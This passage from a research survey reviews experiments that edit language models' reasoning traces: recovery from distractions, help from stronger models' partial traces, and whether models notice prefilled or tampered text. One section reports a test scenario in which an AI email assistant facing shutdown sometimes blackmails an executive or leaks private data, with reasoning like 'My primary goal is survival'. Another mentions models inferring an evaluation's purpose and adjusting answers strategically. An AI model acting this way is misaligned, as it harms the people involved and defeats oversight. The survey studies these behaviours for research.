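On average, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Models with higher benchmark scores did not consistently recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B has the best score in mathematics but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

The data only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that stronger models are often more fragile. In mathematics, the correlation between a model's own score and its recovery is −0.20 across the 15 models, and it disappears when AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B are excluded. In coding, the correlation is −0.39 across 14 models, which could still be due to chance.

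Distraction reduced recovery most at the start of the trace. Average recovery was 56% when the other problem came first, 77% after a fifth of the model's own trace, and 80% or 81% at the later points. Li and Goyal suggest the opening matters because models usually restate the question there. When they kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery from a distraction at the start rose to about 84%.

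However, keeping the first paragraph also changed results it should not have affected. A trace that keeps its first fifth should already include its opening paragraph, yet R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained 28 points there, and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 29.5 points at the 80% position. Something else probably differed between the two runs, so the size of the benefit at the start is also uncertain.

The tested model had written its own distractions, so Li and Goyal repeated the test with distractions written by five other models. Average recovery was 74.4%, almost the same as before, so the harm comes from the text being on the wrong subject, regardless of which model wrote it. On a broader set of problems, doubling the length of the distraction lowered average recovery only from 51% to 47%.

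QwQ-32B recovered from about 97% of the early unrelated openings in the seven-edit benchmark, but from only 53% of the distractions placed at the start of its reasoning here. These distractions are longer, concern the same kind of problem and come before any reasoning of the model's own. In those respects they resemble the irrelevant thoughts that Yang and colleagues used to mislead their models.

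### Help beyond a model's ability

To test whether another model's reasoning helps, Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They then had the model continue from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. They tested ten models, leaving out the five strongest because these failed too few problems.

Some mathematics problems were beyond all ten models, each of which had solved each problem at most once in eight unaided attempts. On these problems, no model's average success rate exceeded 9.2%, and the best rate was 14.2% even with 80% of the stronger model's trace in place. The models' unaided success rate was between 0% and 12.5%, so the help may have added very little.

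Each model did better on its own list of failures, with success rates between 19.7% and 35.0%. The weaker models had the highest rates only because their failures include many moderately hard problems, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fails mainly on very hard ones. On the common problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has the highest success rate and the 1.5B distillation the lowest.

Some of the success on these lists requires no reasoning, because the supplied reasoning already contains the answer and the model can copy it. This is called *answer leakage*. On average, 18.6% of the supplied beginnings contained the correct answer, while the models succeeded 26.7% of the time. Models did not always use a supplied answer. When given 80% of the stronger model's trace, the 1.5B distillation succeeded in 43.0% of cases, although 46.2% of the beginnings contained the answer.

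Familiarity with the helper's style made no clear difference. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning traces, but it succeeded 30.6% of the time with QwQ-32B's help and 35.7% with DeepSeek-R1's. The comparison is rough because the helpers did not all work on the same problems.

In coding, success on the common problems was higher, between 20.9% and 47.3%. To find out how much of this came directly from the supplied text, Li and Goyal closed the trace right after it, which forced the model to answer without further reasoning. They conclude that the models can't genuinely continue the reasoning, because forced answers were about as good as those given after continuing. Their figures support this for only some models. With 80% of the trace, three of the seven models did at least as well when forced to answer as when allowed to continue. With 20%, OpenThinker3-1.5B solved 29.4% of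 its problems when allowed to continue and 10.4% when forced to answer.

### How training affects recovery

Models that learnt from DeepSeek-R1 generally recovered less well than those that learnt from QwQ-32B or larger Qwen3 models. Li and Goyal therefore tested whether a model inherits this weakness from its teacher. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics traces by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, using only traces that reached the right answer. After 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distraction significantly less often than the others, though they did about as well on ordinary problems and when given help.

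Because none of the training traces ended in a wrong answer, the weakness probably comes from how AM-Thinking-32B writes, though the experiment doesn't identify which feature of its writing is responsible. A next step would be to compare how often the three teachers question themselves or return to the problem statement.

Li and Goyal then trained AM-Thinking-32B's students further with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several of a model's attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Accuracy on ordinary problems rose by 5 to 8 points and success with help by about 8.

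They suggest that reinforcement learning works because the model encounters its own failed attempts and is rewarded for recovering, whereas in imitation training it sees only successes. They did not test this explanation. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B recovered poorly even though it had reinforcement learning after imitation training.

The amount of training data also matters. LIMO-32B, which had the lowest recovery rate, was trained on only 817 carefully chosen examples. When Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on similarly small sets, recovery varied widely between checkpoints (versions saved during training) with similar benchmark scores. Recovery varied much less in models trained on 8,000 or more examples. LIMO-32B's poor result may therefore partly reflect which checkpoint its developers released.

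### Partial traces that do help

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, found that weaker models can often use a stronger model's unfinished reasoning. Three stronger models (Qwen3-4B, its Thinking version and GPT-OSS-20B) wrote reasoning traces for four weaker ones. The researchers divided each trace into ten parts of similar length and gave the weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace.

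At each cut, the receiver answered in two modes. In the *forced-answer* mode, the trace was closed, so the receiver had to answer immediately. In the *free-continuation* mode, it could reason further first. The forced answer shows what a model can extract from the existing text, while free continuation shows whether the model can build on it.

In the two-digit puzzle, the answer 64 first appears in step 4. If the trace stops after step 3, a receiver in the forced-answer mode has to solve 500 + N = 9N − 12 without writing any intermediate steps. If the trace stops after step 4, it only has to copy 64. In the free-continuation mode, a receiver that can solve simple equations should succeed even when the trace stops after step 3.

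Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each problem, they compared the first cut at which a receiver got the answer right with the first cut at which the provider's trace contained the right answer. In the forced-answer mode, 94.5% of first successes came at or after the cut where the answer appeared in the trace, while in the free-continuation mode 88.1% came before it.

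The AIME leakage test checked whether the correct number appeared anywhere in the trace. A number such as 25 can easily appear earlier in an unrelated calculation, and the test would then place the leakage too early. This would make the 94.5% figure too high and the 88.1% figure too low.

Another problem works in the opposite direction. Recording the first success gives a receiver a new chance at every cut. Suppose that the supplied text doesn't help at all and that each of a receiver's answers is right 30% of the time. Cheng and colleagues took the most common of five answers at each cut, and the probability that at least three of five are right is

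$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} \, 0.3^{\,j} \, 0.7^{\,5-j} \approx 0.16$$

If the answer leaks at the eighth cut, the receiver has seven chances before then, and the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.84^7$, or about 70%. Some of the early successes may therefore be luck. Running the receiver as many times with no supplied text would show how many. Luck alone can't explain the results, because accuracy generally rose as the receivers saw more of the trace.

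The researchers also looked at 494 AIME cases in which a receiver failed with no supplied text but succeeded when given part of a trace that didn't yet contain the answer. A language model judged that the text mainly supplied an approach in 235 cases and concrete progress, such as a derived equation, in 234. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. In one case, the supplied text did little more than define the losing positions in a token-removal game and explain how to calculate them. The researchers agreed with the judge in 42 of the 50 cases they checked, so these counts are approximate.

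The importance of leakage depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, 64.4% of first successes in the forced-answer mode came before leakage, probably because the receivers often recalled or guessed the answer. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid, receivers in the forced-answer mode had seen an average of 82.8% of the grid's entries at their first success, compared with 37.7% for receivers that could continue reasoning.

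On AIME, the providers solved between 70% and 84% of the problems, and the receivers solved between 16% and 46% on their own. With complete traces, the average gap between them shrank to 0.17 points. A complete trace normally states the answer, so this shows little more than that the receivers can copy it.

Training on partial solutions may teach a model to solve hard problems without them, but their source and length matter. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to hard problems that come with a partial solution. When the partial solutions came from a different model family and were mostly long, training had limited benefit on problems without them, even after 800 rounds.

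### Eight tokens from a weaker model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes 8 Tokens*, found that very short insertions by a weaker model helped a stronger one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the first 50 tokens of a solution, Gemma-3-4B added a few more, and Qwen finished it. Gemma solves far fewer problems than Qwen (40.7% versus 58.3% on the study's benchmarks), so its tokens serve to move Qwen off its usual approach rather than to teach it.

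The test used problems that Qwen had failed four times in a row. Pass@8, the share of problems on which at least one of eight attempts succeeds, was 18.1% when Qwen worked alone, 23.2% with 8 tokens from Gemma, 26.6% with 16 and 24.3% with 32.

These percentages are consistent with Qwen solving 32 of 177 problems alone and 41 with eight tokens. That nine-problem gain could easily be chance. The 15-problem gain with 16 tokens is somewhat more convincing. Wang and colleagues report that insertions consistently beat the baseline across the positions and lengths they tried, which is further evidence of a real effect.

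The baseline did not include insertions by Qwen itself at the same point, so this test can't show that the benefit depends on the text coming from another model. A training experiment comes closer to showing this. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, because no attempt scores above the average. If a few tokens from another model lead to even one success, the model can learn from that problem.

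Wang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen to favour short insertions that led to right answers. Its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.2% when Gemma wrote most of the insertions and to 61.9% when Qwen wrote all of them. Ordinary GRPO with the same number of samples reached 62.3%. The higher accuracy with Gemma suggests that a second model adds useful variety, though a gap of about two points on 1,763 problems is not conclusive.

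### Why help works in some studies and fails in others

Li and Goyal gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace, as did Cheng and colleagues. The two groups' results appear to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. The table sorts the mathematics results by how well the receiving model did without help.

| Problems | Success without help | Success with another model's reasoning |
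|---|---|---|
| Solved by the receiver in all eight attempts | 100% of the eight attempts | 98.1–99.7% |
| All MATH test problems, Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 41.8–55.3% after Gemma-3-4B's start |
| Solved by the receiver at most once in eight attempts | 0–12.5% | 19.7–35.0% |
| Solved by each of ten models at most once in eight attempts | 0–12.5% | 3.0–9.2% |

Help can improve the receiver's results only if the receiver sometimes fails without it and can do the remaining work. In the two-digit puzzle, a model that can solve equations but doesn't write the new number as 500 + N on its own gains a lot from step 2, while one that can't solve equations gains nothing until step 4, when it can copy the answer.

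Cheng and colleagues did not exclude problems that a receiver could sometimes solve, so their receivers often needed only a good approach or one intermediate result. Li and Goyal built their common set from problems that ten models had almost always failed to solve. A receiver could lack several of the abilities these problems require, and a partial trace can make up for only some of them.

The studies also count success differently. Li and Goyal averaged over all attempts, while Cheng and colleagues recorded the first success across many cuts, and Wang and colleagues needed only one success in eight attempts. If all the problems in the eight-token study were equally hard, a Pass@8 of 18.1% would correspond to a success rate $p$ per attempt of

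$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.181)^{1/8} \approx 2.5\%$$

The same calculation gives about 3.2% with eight tokens from Gemma. An insertion can therefore "open up" hard problems by this measure even if, as Li and Goyal found, most attempts fail despite a strong model's help.

Ability can't explain the distraction results in the same way. All 15 models had solved each of those 200 problems in eight out of eight attempts, yet their recovery rates ranged from 29.3% to 98.4%. The training experiments suggest that a model's recovery rate depends more on the reasoning it learnt from than on how many problems it can solve.

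## Whether models notice the edit, and whether it resembles their own reasoning

All of these experiments put text in a model's trace and assume that the model continues as if it had written the text itself. But a model that notices the edit may react to the tampering instead of the content. And if the model would never have written the inserted text, the text's effect may reveal little about the model's ordinary reasoning. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model may follow uncharacteristic text without noticing the edit.

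### How much noticing could distort a result

Suppose that a model notices an edit in a fraction $d$ of its runs, and that it then always discards the inserted text and does as well as it would have without it. The edit can do harm only in the remaining runs. If it lowers accuracy by $e$ in those runs, the experimenter measures

$$(1 - d)\,e$$

A measured drop of 10 points would then mean a real effect of 11 points if the model noticed 10% of the edits, 15 points if it noticed 35%, and 50 points if it noticed 80%. Occasional noticing therefore changes the measured drop only slightly, but frequent noticing could hide most of an edit's effect.

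The formula doesn't cover the case that worries Napa and colleagues, in which a model infers the purpose of an evaluation from the edits and strategically adjusts its answers.

### Asking models about their traces

Napa and colleagues tested six edits on four open-weight reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, deleted one step, deleted the second half of the trace, paraphrased one step, paraphrased the whole text, or replaced the trace with another model's.

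In the main test, each model was warned that someone might have modified its reasoning and asked whether anyone had. Half of the traces had been edited, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The four models generally did only modestly better, and the difference was often not significant, even when half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, they did not comment when half of their trace was missing or when it had been replaced with another model's.

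Some of the uncertainty comes from small samples. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so a model needs an accuracy of about 68% to be clearly better than chance. With the 200 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, about 57% is enough.

In a second version of the test, the researchers edited the first half of the trace and let the model finish its reasoning. They wanted to know whether models notice edits while they are still reasoning, but they scored only a verdict in the final output. Several accuracies in this version were below 50%, which a simple failure to notice can't explain. If a model can't tell edited traces from unedited ones and answers "modified" with probability $y$ in both cases, its accuracy is

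$$\tfrac{1}{2}y + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - y) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the inserted sentence was related to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below chance. A related sentence is probably harder to spot than an irrelevant one, but that doesn't explain such a large drop. To score well below chance, a model has to call unedited traces modified more often than edited ones, or the scoring has to count missing verdicts as errors.

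The models had no clear advantage on their own traces. No model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro differed significantly when the researchers gave it edited traces by other models and told it that other models had written them. This suggests that the models look for general oddities and don't recognise their own writing.

Napa and colleagues were following up an informal study of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by Cywiński and colleagues (2025). Those models also rarely flagged edits to their reasoning, but were more likely to flag edits that contradicted their instructions or affected their decisions. A wrong step or a fabricated lemma is meant to affect the answer, so models may notice it more often than a missing sentence. The 2026 study did not test this, because none of its six edits introduces a plausible false claim.

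### Finding the edit

Napa and colleagues also told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked them to locate it. On MMLU-Pro, the models found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent of cases, close to the 2% expected from picking a sentence at random in a 50-sentence trace.

The models did far better when the inserted sentence was irrelevant, scoring between 42.5% (GPT-OSS) and 89.5% (Qwen). This sentence, about the Amazon rainforest and the climate, was always the same, and it stands out in the middle of a physics problem.

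Kimi detected some subtler edits from inconsistencies in the trace. It found a deleted step because the trace discussed answer options A to G and then went straight to I. It found a paraphrased step because the trace used the phrase "This means" for every option except one. Any careful reader could spot these inconsistencies without having written the trace.

By the same reasoning, models could easily spot the Wikipedia paragraph in the seven-edit benchmark, while a wrong step in a suitable style would be much harder to recognize as inserted. Models in that benchmark often wrote "Wait, no" after a false step, but objecting to the content doesn't show that they suspected another author.

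### Edited answers and Claude Opus 4.5

Outsiders generally can't edit the reasoning of proprietary models, so in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited the models' replies to the user instead. They asked simple preference questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained.

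The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejects. The text was about the first 25 words of the answer, a complete earlier reply, or a passage marked as thinking at the start of the visible answer. After the model continued, they asked it whether it had written all of the text itself.

Opus flagged between 9% and 35% of the edited texts, depending on the version, and none of the unedited ones. The researchers summarise this as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on edited and unedited text:

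$$\frac{0.35 + 1.00}{2} \approx 0.68$$

This is directly comparable with the accuracies in the tests of edited reasoning, where half of the traces were edited. By that measure, Opus at its best is only moderately better than chance. It stands out because its flags are reliable. A model that flagged 67% of edited texts and 32% of unedited ones would get almost the same score, but about a third of its flags would be wrong.

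The 35% is poor evidence about edits to a real reasoning trace, even though it comes from the version with visible thinking, which looks like the closest match. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons Opus gave for its accusations, and 97% of those in this version were about an unusual structure. This was almost always the visible marker around the thinking, which Opus rarely writes for casual questions. A real reasoning trace has its own field and needs no such marker.

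How the researchers asked also made a large difference. Letting Opus reason before its verdict raised balanced accuracy in the visible-thinking version from 72% to 96%. (The main results give 68% for the same starting condition.) Accuracy fell in every version when the researchers left out the explanation of prefill attacks. The 9% to 35% range is therefore closer to a minimum for what Opus can detect when asked.

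In most of the experiments in earlier sections, researchers don't ask the model whether anything was edited. Wang and colleagues also tested this situation by replacing an assistant turn in ordinary conversations and telling 14 models simply to continue. The models almost never commented on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Yet when the researchers asked for the probability of tampering, Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of replaced turns from original ones.

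A model can also deny writing a text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. In software-engineering transcripts, Opus 4.6 denied having written almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 judged authorship partly by hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had added to another model's messages, and its verdicts changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

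### Reporting an edit and responding to it

A model can reject inserted text without reporting it. Wang and colleagues counted a model as *resisting* when its final answer moved away from the inserted position. For Opus in the visible-thinking version, their figures imply roughly this split, in percent of all cases:

| | Flagged the edit | Did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the inserted position | 24 | 25 |
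| Kept the inserted position | 11 | 40 |

In half of the reversals, the model did not report an edit, and about a third of the reports came without a reversal. Across all models and versions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

The researchers had other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds that Opus flagged the text by 4.7. If Opus flagged 10% of texts in its own style, for example, it would flag 34% of the reworded ones. When the text argued against Opus's preference, the odds of flagging were only 1.7 times as high, but the odds of resistance were 32 times as high. Rewording had no clear effect on resistance.

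The two other Claude models followed this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash instead flagged text mainly because of the position the text took, and style had no measurable effect on what it flagged.

The model was asked about tampering only after it had continued, which makes it harder to conclude that noticing an edit causes a model to resist it. When Opus flagged an earlier reply, it cited a contradiction in half of the cases, typically between that reply and its latest answer. Opus may therefore have suspected a problem because it had already changed its mind.

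If reasoning edits work similarly, most recovery from a wrong step could be a response to the error rather than to suspected tampering. That would be good for recovery tests, but a preference for indie games is very different from a belief about an equation, and nobody has repeated this comparison inside reasoning traces.

### Reactions without a question

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) studied models' unprompted reactions to a much cruder edit. Whenever one of 19 open-weight models wrote "the" in an answer, a program replaced it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from there. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions with 101 different substitutes. Three language models classified the replies by majority vote.

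Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies contained a remark that a word was out of place, and 62% to 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word. Between 12% and 48% still gave the correct answer. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies contained a statement that a word had been replaced.

Models that did comment usually gave an innocent explanation. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. After the word "rowboat" appeared in its answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for its own mistake. Such explanations are reasonable because slips are far more common in text than secret substitutions. Counting only explicit accusations of tampering can therefore miss most of a model's reactions.

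Cetoli also measured *surprisal*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it then wrote:

$$s = -\ln p$$

In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a substitution was higher than in an unedited answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of a token fell by about 42%. Models with a larger rise did not flag the substituted word more often (the correlation between the rise and the share of replies that flagged it was −0.19).

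Higher surprisal shows that an edit can disturb what the model writes next even when the model doesn't report the edit. But it doesn't show that the model noticed interference, because any text predictor is less certain after a nonsense word.

### Evidence from inside the models

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar gap between a model's internal response and its reports. They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it considers many tokens possible:

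$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99%, it falls to 0.06.

When five chat models were given answers written by themselves and by each other, every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, not yet trained as an assistant, showed no such difference, and the effect was nearly absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters. Chat models' entropy was generally three to four times lower on their own text than on other text.

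Surprise is part of the explanation. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that tracks how unexpected the latest token was. When they shifted the activations towards higher surprise, the entropy of the next prediction rose. An inserted step in an unfamiliar style may therefore make the continuation more variable, regardless of its content.

A separate experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-70B would report, when asked, that someone else had written part of its answer. The researchers asked it to think of a food, started its answer with a sentence about haggis and asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. It correctly said yes. Then they replaced the values it had stored while reading the question with values from a request to describe haggis. The stored question now matched the answer, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. The swap had the same effect in all five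 subject areas they tested, even when they made it just before the model gave its verdict.

The model thus seems to compare the answer with what the question would have led it to write, and only when asked. This comparison did not depend on the activations that track surprise. That fits the behavioural results, in which a model's reports of an edit often did not match its responses to it. Similarly, the earlier classifier's ability to separate paraphrased traces from originals does not show that the model would report the difference, because information inside a model need not appear in its reports.

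G. and Lindsey argue that prefilling a model with a reasoning trace puts it in an unfamiliar state, even when the trace is good. They tested short prompts, ordinary answers and models much weaker than the best current ones, so their claim is still a prediction when applied to reasoning traces. Comparing a wrong step with a correct step by the same outside author reduces the effect of unfamiliarity on the results, since both steps should be about equally unfamiliar in style.

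### On-policy and off-policy edits

An edit can be unrepresentative of a model's own reasoning even if the model never notices it. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the tested model could plausibly have written the new text at that point in the trace, and *off-policy* if it would not have. Li and Goyal's distractions were off-policy even though the tested model wrote them, because they belonged to a different problem.

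To make an on-policy edit, the experimenter cuts the trace short, samples many next sentences from the tested model and keeps those with the desired content. Macar and colleagues compared this resampling with ordinary insertion in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Models sometimes blackmail him. In a related scenario, they expose private information as whistleblowers.

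The researchers added sentences that might deter the model, such as doubts about the plan or questions about ethics. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in another context. All three kinds usually had effects close to zero on the final decision, and these were unstable. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some kinds of resampled sentences eliminated the harmful behaviour.

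The next table shows how the model responded in the text immediately around the added sentence, in percent. "Ignored" means the model continued as before, and "changed course" means it substantially altered its approach. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Changed course, blackmail | Ignored, maths | Changed course, maths |
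|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy ones. But they changed course almost equally often whatever the sentence's source, so the large difference in final decisions must arise later. Perhaps the models tend to return to the original plan after an off-policy sentence.

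In mathematics, the models ignored handwritten sentences least and resampled sentences most. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The finding that inserted text has small effects therefore applies to decision tasks and does not necessarily extend to the mathematics problems used for most of the results in this field.

Even in the decision tasks, resampled sentences may work better than off-policy ones partly because they are more specific. One resampled doubt, "However, that's speculative", responds to a particular idea about a passcode. The off-policy doubts were general phrases like "But I'm not sure." A fairer comparison would insert handwritten objections to the same idea.

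The probability of the words does not seem to explain the difference. In a further test, an AI agent constructed the insertions using the probability the tested model assigned to each sentence, but these insertions were still less effective than resampled ones.

### A worked example of resampling

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much a sign error harms a model's work on the two-digit puzzle. The steps would be:

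1. Cut the trace after step 2 and sample 500 possible versions of step 3, stopping each at the end of the step.
2. Sort them by content. Suppose that 470 state the correct equation, 500 + N = 9N − 12, and 20 state the false one, 500 + N = 9N + 12. The other 10 do something else, such as trying a number.
3. Sample five full continuations from each of the 20 false steps, which gives 100 in total. Suppose that 60 reach the right answer.
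4. Sample 100 full continuations from the correct steps. Suppose that 97 reach the right answer.

The error then lowers the success rate by 37 points. If the experimenter also inserts "So 500 + N = 9N + 12", written by another model, and 85 of 100 continuations succeed, the same error appears to lower the rate by only 12 points. The equation is identical in both cases, so the 25-point difference would have to come from how the step is written.

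### When a removed idea comes back

Removing a step may not remove its content, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a *resilience score*, which counts how many rounds of resampling an idea survives.

In the puzzle, the experimenter might remove the correct equation and let the model continue. If the model tries a few numbers and then writes the equation anyway, the score is 1. The experimenter then cuts the trace just before the equation and resamples from there. If the equation appears again, the score rises to 2, and the experimenter makes another cut. If the model then finds the answer by trial and error without writing the equation, the process stops with a score of 2. A program decides whether an idea has returned by comparing numerical representations of the sentences' meanings.

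In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Even when they were completely absent, the final decisions hardly changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival were probably more a justification for the decisions than a cause of them.

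One weakness of this measure of influence is that it uses only continuations in which the idea never returns, and these may be unusual in other ways. For example, in a puzzle trace that never contains the equation, the model may have stopped early or guessed, which would partly explain a lower success rate. Comparing such traces with others of similar length and method would reduce this problem.

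### What resampling costs and what it cannot test

To collect $n$ examples of something that a model writes with probability $q$, an experimenter needs about

$$\frac{n}{q}$$

samples. Twenty sign errors at a rate of 4% take 500 samples, which is affordable because each sample is only one step long. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same number of errors takes 200,000 samples.

Full continuations take more computation, which Macar and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. At their rate of 100 continuations per sentence, a 200-sentence trace would need 20,000, or 50 million tokens if each averages 2,500 tokens. The seven-edit benchmark used 280 continuations per problem for each model.

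A strong model may never write 3 + 4 = 6, however often it is sampled, so an experimenter who wants to know whether it would correct that error has to insert it. Resampling is also of little use when a model almost always makes the same decision, because most of the samples will be rewordings of that decision. And it can't answer questions about text the model didn't write, such as whether the model can continue another model's work.

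In Phan and colleagues' tests, models recovered from their own errors far less often than from inserted slips. Testing a model on resampled errors is therefore the better way to predict how often it will repair its mistakes in normal use, provided it makes enough errors to study.
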